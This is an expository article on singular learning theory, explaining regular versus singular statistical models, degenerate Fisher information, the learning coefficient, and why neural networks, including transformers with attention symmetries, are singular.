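# Regular and Singular Statistical Models, and Why Neural Networks Are Singular

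## What makes a statistical model regular or singular

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of a list of numbers called parameters. Examples include a straight line with a slope, an intercept and some random noise, and a neural network, whose parameters are its weights. Statisticians call a parametric model regular when different parameters always give different distributions and every small change in the parameters has a first-order effect on the distribution. A model that fails either condition is singular. Much of the large-sample theory in statistics textbooks, including the usual penalty for having too many parameters, is proved only for regular models, so those proofs don't cover neural networks, which are singular.

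Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning that covers both regular and singular models. According to Pepin Lehalleur's lecture slides, *Singular learning theory* (2024), its recent applications to deep neural networks come largely from the mathematician Daniel Murfet and his collaborators, including Jesse Hoogland.

### The likelihood, K(w) and the Fisher information matrix

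Let p(y|x,w) be the probability density that the model gives to an output y when the input is x and the parameter is w, a vector with d entries. The data are n independent pairs (x, y) from an unknown true distribution q. The likelihood is the product of p(y|x,w) over all n pairs, treated as a function of w with the data fixed. Its logarithm is easier to work with, so people train a model by minimising the loss Lₙ(w), which is minus the average log-likelihood.

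With unlimited data, minimising that loss is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model:

K(w) = E[ log q(y|x) − log p(y|x,w) ],

where q(y|x) is the true density of y given x, and E is the average over pairs (x, y) from the true distribution. K(w) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. If K(w) = 0 for some parameter w, the true distribution is realisable. The parameters that minimise K(w) form the optimal set.

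The d × d Fisher information matrix I(w) measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in w. Its entry in row i and column j is the product of the derivatives of log p(y|x,w) with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ, averaged over data that follow the model at w. For a direction v in parameter space, vᵀI(w)v is the average squared rate at which log p(y|x,w) changes as w moves along v, so it is never negative. If it is positive for every nonzero v, the matrix is positive definite. If it is zero for some nonzero v, then moving along v has no first-order effect on the distribution, the matrix has determinant zero and no inverse, and w is called a degenerate parameter.

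When the true distribution is realisable, the Fisher matrix at an optimal parameter equals the Hessian of K(w), its matrix of second derivatives. The Fisher matrix therefore gives the curvature of K at its minimum.

All of this becomes concrete in a regression with unit Gaussian noise, y = f(x,w) + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance one. Here log p is −½(y − f(x,w))² plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to wᵢ is the noise times ∂f/∂wᵢ. Averaging over the noise leaves

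Iᵢⱼ(w) = E[ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(∂f/∂wⱼ) ],

where the average runs over the inputs x. K(w) is just as simple: half the mean squared difference between the true function and f(x,w). Liam Carroll's online primer *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* adds a handy test. In this setting the Fisher matrix is degenerate exactly when the derivatives of f with respect to the parameters, taken as functions of x, are linearly dependent.

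### Watanabe's two conditions

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if the map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one (identifiability) and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every parameter. Otherwise the model is singular.

Four one-line regressions show that neither condition implies the other. We scale the inputs so that the average of x² is 1.

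The first example, y = wx, is a regular model. The derivative of wx with respect to w is x, so the Fisher matrix is the single number 1 for every w. Different slopes also give different distributions.

Replacing w by its cube gives the model y = w³x. Cubing is one-to-one, so the model is still identifiable, and it contains exactly the same lines as before. But the derivative with respect to w is now 3w²x and the Fisher information is 9w⁴, which is zero at w = 0, and this single point makes the model singular. Only the parametrisation has changed, so regularity is a property of a parametrised family and not of the set of distributions alone.

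If w is restricted to |w| ≥ 1, the model y = w²x has Fisher information 4w², which is at least 4, so no parameter is degenerate. But w = 2 and w = −2 give the same line, so the model is not identifiable and is therefore also singular by Watanabe's definition.

The last example, y = abx, has two parameters. The derivatives with respect to a and b are bx and ax, and the Fisher matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 at every point of the plane, because doubling a and halving b leaves the line unchanged. If the true slope is 6, the optimal parameters are all the points on the curve ab = 6. If the true slope is 0, they are the points on the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin.

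Unidentifiability does much less harm in y = w²x than in the other unidentifiable model. In y = w²x, two values of w give the same line, and they lie far apart. An even prior therefore leads to a posterior with two identical peaks, one around w = 2 and one around w = −2, and each behaves as it would in a regular model. The second peak doubles the total probability that the model gives to the data, which adds log 2, about 0.69, to the log probability regardless of the number of data points. We could also exclude negative values of w without losing anything. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of equivalent parameter values that are separate from one another and not degenerate.

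A continuum of equivalent parameters makes the Fisher matrix degenerate. Suppose all the parameters on a smooth curve through w give the same distribution, and let v be a nonzero tangent vector to the curve at w. Then log p is constant along the curve, so its derivative in the direction v is zero for every data point, and vᵀI(w)v = 0. The classical theory fails because of this degeneracy, rather than because of duplicate parameters as such. Degeneracy can also occur without duplicates, as in the regression model y = w³x, where the Fisher information is zero at w = 0 even though each w gives a different distribution.

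Authors define "singular" differently. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, call any model that is not regular "strictly singular". Carroll also ties that phrase to the existence of a degenerate parameter, a narrower definition that would exclude y = w²x. Jost, Lê and Schwachhöfer (2017), in *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I*, use "singular" to mean "possibly singular", which includes regular models as a special case. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, loosely describe singular models as ones in which many parameters encode the same function, which would exclude y = w³x. Here, "singular" means "not regular".

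A second definition of regularity depends on the true distribution. Watanabe calls a true distribution regular for a model if there is a single optimal parameter and the Hessian of K is positive definite there. For y = w³x, if the true slope is 8, the optimum is w = 2, where the Fisher information is 144 and the textbook results hold. If the true slope is 0, the optimum is the degenerate point w = 0. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) also requires that the optimum not be on the boundary of the parameter space. The second definition determines how a model behaves on a given problem, since a singular model can behave regularly when the truth lies far from its degenerate parameters.

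### What regularity makes possible, and the step that fails

A Bayesian begins with a prior density φ(w) and multiplies it by the likelihood, which equals exp(−nLₙ(w)). After rescaling, the product is the posterior, the updated belief about w. The integral of the unscaled product over all w is the probability that the model assigns to the whole dataset. The free energy F is the negative logarithm of this probability, so a lower F is better.

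Suppose the problem is regular, with one best parameter. Near it, K(w) is a quadratic bowl that curves upward in every direction. With enough data the loss Lₙ has nearly the same shape around its own minimum ŵ, the maximum likelihood estimate:

Lₙ(w) ≈ Lₙ(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀJ(w − ŵ),

where J is the Hessian. In the exponent, n multiplies this bowl. Parameters much farther than 1/√n from ŵ then have almost no posterior weight, and at that range the terms beyond the quadratic one are negligible. The exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian. So the posterior tends to a normal distribution with covariance J⁻¹/n, a result that goes by the name of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

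The integral of a Gaussian is a standard formula, and replacing the true integral by it is the Laplace approximation:

∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ φ(ŵ) exp(−nLₙ(ŵ)) (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det J)

Take minus the logarithm and gather up everything that does not grow with n:

F ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + constant

Without the constant, this is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz published in 1978 for choosing between models. Its first term measures the misfit and its second penalizes complexity. The penalty arises because the bowl's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in each of d directions, and each direction adds ½ log n to the free energy. At n = 10,000, that is about 4.6 per parameter.

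A Bayesian predicts new data by averaging the model's distributions over the posterior, and the generalisation error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to that average. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, notes that its expected value equals the expected growth in free energy when one more data point arrives, if the free energy is measured relative to the true distribution. If the model is regular and the truth is realisable, that growth is roughly (d/2)(log(n+1) − log n), or d/(2n). With ten parameters and a thousand data points, d/(2n) is 0.005. Murfet and colleagues point out that in regular models the leading term is also d/(2n) when one predicts with the single best-fitting parameter, but that the two methods no longer agree in singular models.

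The formula fails at a degenerate optimum because it divides by √(det J). There det J is zero, so the covariance J⁻¹/n does not exist. The integral on the left is still finite, but the Gaussian on the right no longer resembles it, because the surface around the optimum is flat in some direction, or so nearly flat that it has no quadratic term.

Regular theory can be far off, as in the toy model y = w³x when the true slope is zero. Then K(w) = w⁶/2, and the posterior spreads over a range of about n^(−1/6) instead of the n^(−1/2) that regular theory predicts. With a million data points, that is 0.1 instead of 0.001. The free energy grows by (1/6) log n, a third of the (1/2) log n in BIC.

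In y = abx with a true slope of 6, the valley is curved, and its width shrinks like 1/√n while its length stays the same. The correct penalty is therefore ½ log n, but BIC counts two parameters and gives log n. Counting only the directions in which K curves fixes this case, but it fails when the true slope is 0. Then K = a²b²/2, and every second derivative is zero at the origin, so this method would count no effective parameters. Carroll calls that result "ridiculous" in discussing an example of this type, since K is not zero everywhere around that point. Watanabe's general solution replaces the d/2 in BIC's penalty with another number, the learning coefficient.

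Results outside Bayesian statistics also fail at degenerate parameters. By the Cramér–Rao theorem, the covariance of an unbiased estimator is at least I(w)⁻¹/n, but at a degenerate parameter I(w) has no inverse. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) explain in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* that the maximum likelihood estimate then does not become Gaussian even with unlimited data. BIC therefore loses its justification, as does the Akaike information criterion (AIC), an older rule for choosing models by their expected error. The standard likelihood-ratio test is also affected. In a regular model, the average of its statistic equals the number of parameters. For multilayer perceptrons, the simplest layered neural networks, Fukumizu found that under certain conditions the average grows with log n when the truth lies at a singularity.

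### History up to 2009

Statisticians knew of the problem long before neural networks were common. Amari and colleagues trace it to 1939 papers by Hotelling and Weyl and illustrate it with a mixture of two Gaussians, in which a data point comes from a Gaussian centred at μ₁ with probability v and otherwise from one centred at μ₂. The distribution is the same for every v if the two centres coincide, and for every μ₁ if v is 0. The Fisher matrix is degenerate at all such parameters, which are exactly the ones that matter for deciding whether the data contain two groups or only one.

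Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues credit Hagiwara, Toda and Usui for early work on perceptrons. In 1993, the three tried to use AIC to choose the size of a network, found that it worked badly, and attributed the failure to the model's singular structure. Amari's group at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Japan studied how singularities slow training. In their 2006 review, they complain that statisticians had usually dismissed singular models as pathological, although they are common among the hierarchical models that engineers use.

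Watanabe approached the problem through Bayesian statistics and algebraic geometry. *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* (Watanabe, 2000) states that the posterior of a layered network or a Gaussian mixture does not become normal because the Fisher matrices are singular, and it derives the correct growth of the free energy. With a prior that is positive everywhere, this growth is far smaller than BIC gives. The key tool is Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities, which provides a change of coordinates that turns K(w) into a simple product of powers, however complicated its zero set. Watanabe's web page *singular learning theory* lists a 2007 conference paper that states the conclusion in its title, "Almost all learning machines are singular".

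Watanabe (2009) presented the full theory in the book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, whose preface names mixtures, neural networks, hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks among the models that are "not regular but singular". A hidden Markov model explains a sequence by a hidden state that changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. If a model has two states that emit symbols with the same probabilities, the probabilities of moving between them don't affect the distribution of the data, so a continuum of parameters gives the same distribution. Watanabe later wrote that a model with hierarchical layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules is singular. As stated, this is closer to a rule of thumb than a theorem, and for any particular model one still has to find the directions in which the parameters can move without changing the distribution.

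## Why neural networks are singular

Many different weight settings of a neural network compute the same function, and some of these settings form continuous families. The Fisher matrix is degenerate along such a family, which is enough to make the model singular. But this affects learning only if the weights that fit the data well lie on or near one of these families, which depends on both the data and the network. People disagree about whether those weights do. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob, for example, doubts that trained models are singular.

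### A network with one hidden neuron

The whole argument already appears in a network with one input, one hidden neuron and two weights:

f(x) = a·tanh(bx)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. As in the earlier regressions, y is f(x) plus unit Gaussian noise. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the weights (a, b) and (−a, −b) give the same function. This sign flip does little harm, like the one in y = w²x.

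The derivatives are

∂f/∂a = tanh(bx) and ∂f/∂b = a·x·sech²(bx),

where sech²(z) = 1 − tanh²(z) is the slope of tanh at z. Averaging their products over the inputs gives the entries of the Fisher matrix:

I₁₁ = E[tanh²(bx)]

I₁₂ = I₂₁ = a·E[x·tanh(bx)·sech²(bx)]

I₂₂ = a²·E[x²·sech⁴(bx)]

The determinant is a² times the quantity

E[tanh²(bx)]·E[x²·sech⁴(bx)] − (E[x·tanh(bx)·sech²(bx)])².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if one of the functions tanh(bx) and x·sech²(bx) is a multiple of the other. At b = 0, tanh(bx) is zero for every x, so the determinant is zero. For any other b, tanh(bx) levels off as x grows while x·sech²(bx) falls back towards zero, so neither is a multiple of the other as long as the inputs fill some interval. The Fisher matrix is therefore degenerate exactly where ab = 0, on the two axes of the (a, b) plane.

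Every point on the axes gives the zero function. If the true function is 2·tanh(x), the optimal weights are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The Fisher matrix is invertible at both, and the textbook theory holds apart from the extra log 2. If the true function is zero, the optimal set consists of both axes, and close to the origin K(w) is about a²b²E[x²]/2, just as in y = abx with a true slope of zero.

### Symmetries that make every weight setting degenerate

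Many networks replace tanh with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. We can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c, and the network still computes the same function. As c varies, the weights trace out a curve. For a single neuron q·ReLU(wx + b), differentiating along this curve at c = 1 gives

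w·∂f/∂w + b·∂f/∂b − q·∂f/∂q = 0.

Where the neuron is active, the three terms are qwx, qb and −q(wx + b), which sum to zero. Where it is inactive, all three are zero.

Murfet and colleagues prove the same relation for each hidden neuron in a ReLU network of any depth. The Fisher matrix is therefore degenerate at every weight setting where some hidden neuron has a nonzero weight or bias. The Laplace approximation is valid at some optima of the tanh network, such as (2, 1), but not at any optimum of a ReLU network.

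Scaling by itself is a mild kind of degeneracy, though. Each hidden neuron adds one flat direction, and K can still curve upward in all the others, as it did across the valley ab = 6. Murfet and colleagues correctly write that scaling is "only one source" of degeneracy, but the experiment they cite gives a wrong estimate of the learning coefficient. They took a ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden neurons and 21 parameters, and generated data from a setting that uses all five neurons. Subtracting the five scaling directions leaves 16. The true function bends along five different lines, one for each neuron, which makes the derivatives in those 16 directions linearly independent. K therefore curves upward in all 16, and the learning coefficient is 8. Their sampling procedure returned about 0.56, probably because it failed to explore the posterior properly.

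Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have a larger symmetry. In each attention head, the matrices W_Q and W_K turn every token's vector into two shorter vectors, a query and a key. The head scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, so the scores depend on the two matrices only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q by W_Q·U and W_Kᵀ by U⁻¹·W_Kᵀ, for any invertible matrix U, leaves this product unchanged. If the queries and keys have 64 entries, U has 64² = 4,096 free entries, so the weights can move in 4,096 directions without changing the head's output. The value and output matrices, which determine what the head passes on from the tokens it attends to, also enter only as a product, so they add another 4,096 directions.

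Many recent models use rotary position encodings, which rotate successive pairs of entries in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. This shrinks the query–key symmetry because it puts a rotation matrix R between the two weight matrices, and U cancels only if it commutes with R for every distance between tokens. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that the matrices U that still cancel rotate and rescale each pair of entries separately. Each pair has one angle and one scale, so a head with 64 entries keeps 64 free directions instead of 4,096. The value–output symmetry is unaffected, and every weight setting is still degenerate. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, find the same reduced symmetry and conclude from it that the angles between a head's query vectors can differ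 between two weight settings that compute the same function.

### Redundant neurons

Tanh networks have no scaling symmetry, so only special weight settings are degenerate. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, worked out which ones, because he wanted to choose training inputs by a method that requires the inverse of the Fisher matrix. His theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, where the sigmoid is tanh shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the inputs have a continuous, positive density everywhere, the Fisher matrix is degenerate if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

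- a hidden neuron's incoming weights are all zero, so its output is constant;
- a hidden neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, so the network doesn't use it;
- two hidden neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, up to an overall sign, so one duplicates the other.

Each condition produces a continuous family of parameters that give the same function. An unused neuron can have any incoming weights. A change in a constant neuron's contribution can be offset by the output bias. With duplicates, one outgoing weight can grow while the other shrinks. The harder half of the theorem is proving that no other condition causes degeneracy. Fukumizu's proof extends the neurons' outputs to complex inputs, where each sigmoid becomes infinite at certain points. These points differ for neurons that are not duplicates, so their derivatives cannot cancel one another.

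Weights drawn at random have probability zero of meeting any of these conditions. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) compares tanh networks with and without redundant neurons in their single hidden layer. If no neuron is redundant, the only other weight settings that give the same function come from reordering the neurons and flipping their signs. With ten neurons, there are 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings, all isolated from one another. If at least one neuron is redundant, the equivalent settings form a single connected set, because two other neurons can be swapped gradually using the spare one without changing the function. When the function needs at most half of the neurons, a path of seven or fewer straight segments links any two of these settings.

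Weights chosen at random form a redundant setting with probability zero, but training does not choose weights at random. The redundant settings are exactly those whose function a smaller network could compute. If a network has ten hidden neurons and the true function needs only six, every optimal setting is therefore redundant, and the posterior concentrates around degenerate parameters as data accumulate. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that learning may favour redundant settings because they are parsimonious, though his theorems describe the parameter space, not the training process.

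*Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for deep networks, but only for those whose neurons raise their input to a power r. Scaling makes every weight setting degenerate here too, so the paper identifies where the rank of the Fisher matrix falls below its usual value. This happens exactly where some neuron is inactive or has incoming weights proportional to those of another neuron in its layer. The proof requires r to exceed 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), where L is the number of layers and D is the largest width. For three layers of width ten, this bound is 72,900, so the theorem does not cover any network that people would train.

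### What redundancy adds to logistic regression

Redundancy may also explain why neural networks can do something that identifiable models cannot. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) proves two theorems about the best possible fit with unlimited data. One is that if the average of y depends on x at all, the best-fitting network has a smaller mean squared error than the best constant prediction. A single hidden neuron is enough if it is of the sigmoid type and x has a density, while a ReLU network needs at least two neurons in its last hidden layer.

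The other theorem concerns smooth models that can express a constant function at a parameter where the Fisher matrix is invertible, provided that parameters far from that one never give nearly the same function. Under mild technical conditions, for any such model there is a non-constant relationship between x and y that the model fits best with the constant function, so it learns nothing about how y depends on x.

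Chatterjee and Sudijono illustrate this with logistic regression, σ(α + βx), and a network with one hidden neuron, γ + δσ(α + βx), where σ is the sigmoid. Let x be standard normal, and let y be 1 with probability ½ + εg(x), where ε is small and g is a bounded function that is symmetric about zero and averages to zero. The logistic curve with the lowest squared error is then the flat line at ½, but the network can achieve a lower error.

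The logistic model's derivatives with respect to its parameters are σ′ and xσ′, which are linearly independent, so the Fisher matrix is invertible. The flat line at ½ corresponds to the single parameter α = β = 0. Small changes from that point add multiples of 1 and x, and g is uncorrelated with both. The network's derivatives are δσ′, δxσ′, 1 and σ. If δ = 0, the first two vanish, and if β = 0, σ is a multiple of 1, so the Fisher matrix is degenerate wherever the network computes a constant. The network can produce the flat line at ½ with γ = ½, δ = 0 and any α and β. Raising δ from zero then adds a multiple of σ(α + βx) for any chosen α and β, and some of these curves correlate with g.

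These theorems do not guarantee that gradient descent finds the better fit or that the improvement is large. A lack of identifiability is also not enough by itself to guarantee a better fit. The model y = abx + c is unidentifiable, but it contains only straight lines, so it fits y = x² no better than a constant does when the inputs are symmetric about zero.

### Can the symmetries be divided out?

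If scaling is the only source of the degeneracy, we can remove it by fixing the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector, and then count the parameters that remain.

This is partly right, as *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves for networks that compute polynomials. Suppose the network has d parameters and s dimensions of symmetry, and that at every optimal weight setting the function responds at first order to changes in all of the other d − s directions. Then the learning coefficient is (d − s)/2, the same as for a regular model with d − s parameters. This holds for a typical true function, and can hold even where the set of functions crosses itself, because each weight setting is affected only by its own branch.

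The symmetry count fails where moving the parameters in some other direction also has no first-order effect on the function. Graziani shows that if only r of the d − s directions have a first-order effect at an optimal setting inside the parameter domain, the learning coefficient is at most (d − s + r)/4, even when no neuron is redundant. The simplest example with redundant neurons is f(x) = b·a²·x², which has two weights and one scaling symmetry. If the true function is not zero, the learning coefficient is ½, as the symmetry count predicts. If the true function is zero, it is ¼, whereas BIC would use 1.

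Dividing out symmetries works locally when the redundancy has the same dimension everywhere. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) studies a common fine-tuning method where this dimension varies. Low-rank adaptation freezes a weight matrix and adds a trainable product BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A is a short wide one. If the frozen matrix is 1,000 by 1,000 and B has eight columns, the pairs equivalent to a given (B, A) form a 64-dimensional family when BA has rank eight. But if the best update is zero, setting B = 0 leaves all 8,000 entries of A free. Subtracting 64 dimensions everywhere would leave thousands of flat directions at that point. The one-neuron tanh network has no continuous symmetry. Dividing out its sign flip halves the plane but leaves the cross where ab = 0.

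Fukumizu proposed a different remedy, deleting redundant neurons during training. His algorithm removes a neuron when its mean squared contribution to the output falls below a constant divided by n. The resulting smaller network is regular at its weights, but its size depends on the data, whereas the textbook formulas assume a size fixed in advance.

### When the truth is only near a singularity

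It is also fair to object that real data practically never come from a function that needs exactly six neurons, so the truth never sits exactly on a singularity. Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, calculated what happens when it is merely close. Their model is

y = a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N·e_N(x)) + noise,

where the eⱼ are fixed functions with mean square one and no correlation between them. Setting wⱼ = abⱼ turns this into an ordinary linear regression with N coefficients, which is regular and has a generalisation error of about N/(2n). The two models contain the same distributions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the parametrisation. Watanabe and Amari give the true coefficient vector w a length of t/√n, which puts it at the edge of what n data points can detect.

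The singular model's error is C/(2n), where C depends on N and t. At the singularity, where t = 0, C is 1 for every N. As t grows, C approaches N. For N = 4, 5 and 6, the computed values of C stay below N at every distance, so the singular model always predicts better than the regular model. For N = 2 it predicts worse once t exceeds 2.8, and for N = 3 it predicts worse when t is between 3.8 and 6.8. With 1,000 data points, t = 2.8 means a true coefficient vector of length 0.09. Far from the singularity, C is about N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/t², so the differences are small. At t = 10, C is about 2.01 instead of 2 for N = 2, and 5.85 instead of 6 for N = 6.

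Since the two models contain the same distributions, the gap must come from the prior. A smooth prior on a and b implies a prior on w with a sharp peak at zero, because w is small whenever a is small. The peak pulls estimates towards zero, which helps when the true w is close to zero and can hurt when it is somewhat farther away.

A singularity therefore affects learning at nearby parameters too, but only within a distance that shrinks like 1/√n. If the truth is fixed and lies off the singularity, t grows with √n and the effect fades. The objection therefore holds for a small model with plenty of data. It may not hold for a large network if many of its neurons contribute too little for the available data to pin down, because each of those neurons then has its own small t. That is plausible, but a calculation with a single product ab cannot establish it for a network with millions of neurons.

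## What singularity implies for generalisation

A network with 500,000 weights can learn to read handwritten digits from 50,000 labelled images and then classify new images well. The regular formula for the generalisation error, d/(2n), gives 5 for this network, which is absurd, because guessing evenly among the ten digits gives an error of at most log 10, or about 2.3. Singular learning theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which can be much smaller. With λ = 2,500, for example, the predicted error would be 0.05. Watanabe proved that this replacement is correct for Bayesian prediction from large amounts of data. It is harder to establish whether it explains the behaviour of networks trained by gradient descent.

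### The volume of nearly optimal parameters

Suppose the truth is realisable, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) < ε. When ε is small,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In a regular model, the region K(w) < ε is a small ellipsoid about √ε wide in each of d directions. Its volume therefore scales as ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so more of the parameter space is nearly optimal.

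Watanabe (2009), in *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, obtains λ from Hironaka's theorem. The theorem gives local coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which K is a product of even powers uⱼ^(2kⱼ) and the prior's volume element is a product of powers |uⱼ|^(hⱼ) times a smooth positive factor. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) in any of these coordinate systems, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one system that attain it.

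For the one-neuron tanh network a·tanh(bx), if the true function is zero, K is close to a constant times a²b² near the origin, and we can set the constant to 1. This is already a product of even powers, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both a and b. Both ratios equal ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2, whereas d/2 = 1. The regular case, K = a² + b², needs a change of coordinates. Substituting a = u and b = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies the area element by |u|, so the ratio for u is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches d/2.

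Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses a²b² on the square [−1,1]² to show how large the region near a singular function's minimum can be. The region a²b² < ε is a cross-shaped neighbourhood of the two axes, with area 4√ε(1 + log(1/√ε)). At ε = 0.0001 this is about 0.224, or 5.6% of the square. The region a² + b² < ε is a disc with an area of about 0.0003, roughly 700 times smaller.

Near a point such as (0.5, 0), K is about b²/4, which gives the same λ = ½ as at the crossing point, but with m = 1. Ferry and colleagues give the general rule that the smallest local λ determines λ for the whole model, and that the largest m among the tied points applies when there is a tie. The origin differs from these other points only in having a larger m, so the posterior concentrates there very slowly as n grows. With a uniform prior, and ignoring the noise in the data, the central square with |a|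 and |b| below 0.1, which covers 1% of the area, holds about 18% of the posterior at n = 10,000 and only 55% at n = 100 million.

### The free energy and the generalisation error

The posterior gives a parameter roughly the weight exp(−nK(w)), so a parameter keeps an appreciable weight only if K(w) is below about 1/n. The free energy, measured relative to the true distribution, is therefore close to −log V(1/n). Watanabe made this argument rigorous:

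F = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded,

where Sₙ is the average of minus the log-density that the true distribution gives to the data. For the tanh network with a true function of zero and n = 10,000, the two complexity terms come to 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4, compared with 9.2 for a regular model with two parameters. Integrating exp(−nK) exactly over the square gives 3.0 and 9.5, so the bounded term is small in this example.

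The same step as in the regular case then gives an expected generalisation error of about λ/n. For the tanh network this is 1/(2n), half the regular value, which agrees with the C = 1 that Watanabe and Amari found at the singularity of their model.

In a regression with unit noise, half the mean squared error on new data exceeds its minimum by about λ/n. Watanabe also shows that the training error is below the test error by about 2ν/n. Here ν, the singular fluctuation, is half the posterior variance of the predictions, summed over the training points and averaged over datasets in the limit of large n. In regular models λ and ν both equal d/2, but in singular models they can differ. A small λ therefore means good predictions, but not necessarily a small gap between training and test error.

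These theorems rest on several assumptions:

- Predictions average over the exact Bayesian posterior, and the data points are independent.
- The model stays fixed while n grows.
- The parameter set is closed and bounded, and the model is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every parameter.
- The truth is realisable, or at least satisfies a weaker condition, relatively finite variance. This requires the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between an optimal parameter and w to be at most a constant times its mean.

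ReLU networks violate the analyticity assumption because the ReLU function has a kink at zero. The theory also holds the number of parameters d fixed while the sample size n grows without limit, which fits large language models poorly because they have so many weights. In addition, nobody computes the exact posterior for these models.

### The experiments of 2020

Murfet and colleagues tried to show that λ is smaller when the true function is simpler. They used the previous section's network, which has five hidden ReLU neurons and 21 parameters, and generated 1,000 data points from functions that need three, four or five neurons. The estimates of λ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555, with standard deviations of 0.027, 0.025 and 0.002. If the model were regular, λ would be 10.5.

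The estimates rise in the predicted order, but by only 0.029 in total, about one standard deviation of the first estimate. They are also far too low, since the correct value for the five-neuron function is 8. The paper cites nearly identical results with SiLU, a smooth and analytic approximation to ReLU, as support, but the same sampling procedure could easily fail in the same way on two such similar networks. The estimates are best read as an early attempt and don't confirm the theory.

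Another experiment in the paper compared Bayesian averaging with ordinary trained weights. The networks had three inputs, and the true function was itself a randomly initialised network. The researchers trained each network, froze its early layers, and sampled the last two layers from their posterior. They plotted test error against 1/n and measured the slope, which corresponds to λ. Across four architectures, the slopes were 9.7, 1.3, 3.1 and 0.8 with sampling, and 10.7, 1.4, 5.3 and 2.0 with the trained weights alone. Averaging lowered the slope in every case, by between 9% and 58%.

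This agrees with Watanabe's result that a single best-fitting parameter has an error of C/n, where C is generally greater than λ. However, it does not test λ/n, because the early layers stayed fixed and nobody knew the true λ. In the 2022 journal version, Murfet and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, researchers had checked λ/n experimentally only for simple reduced-rank regression, a linear model whose coefficient matrix is a product of two smaller matrices.

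The Laplace approximation performed terribly in the same comparison, with slopes above 1,000. But it also performed terribly when applied to the last layer alone, where the researchers had expected it to be sound. The kind of singularity they describe can't easily explain that failure, and a numerical problem seems at least as likely.

### Can λ explain why neural networks generalise?

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that singularity cannot explain why neural networks generalise. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he compares the digit-reading network with a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points, which we would expect to generalise very badly. Redundant parameters don't explain why the network does better, since networks can usually fit randomly labelled images too. They can therefore express many functions that fit the training data but generalise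 badly, yet training tends to find ones that generalise well.

Skalse's main point is that a low λ need not mean a simple function. His example is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

He says that, given the single data point (1, 1), this model will favour a complicated solution such as x⁴ because more directions in parameter space leave that function unchanged.

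The example does not work as written. If the inputs take at least five different values, K behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient contributes ½ to λ whether its true value is zero or not, so λ = 5/2 for every true polynomial in the model, and only m differs. A coefficient that is a product of k parameters adds k − 1 to m if its true value is zero, and nothing otherwise. So m is 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for x⁴, and the constant is favoured when λ is tied. If every input is 1, as in Skalse's single data point, all the parameters that fit have λ = ½ and m = 1.

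But his conclusion still holds, because other models provide the example he needed. In y = (6 + w³)x, λ is 1/6 if the true slope is 6 and ½ if it is zero. Measured by λ, a slope of 6 is simpler than a slope of zero, only because of how the model uses its parameter.

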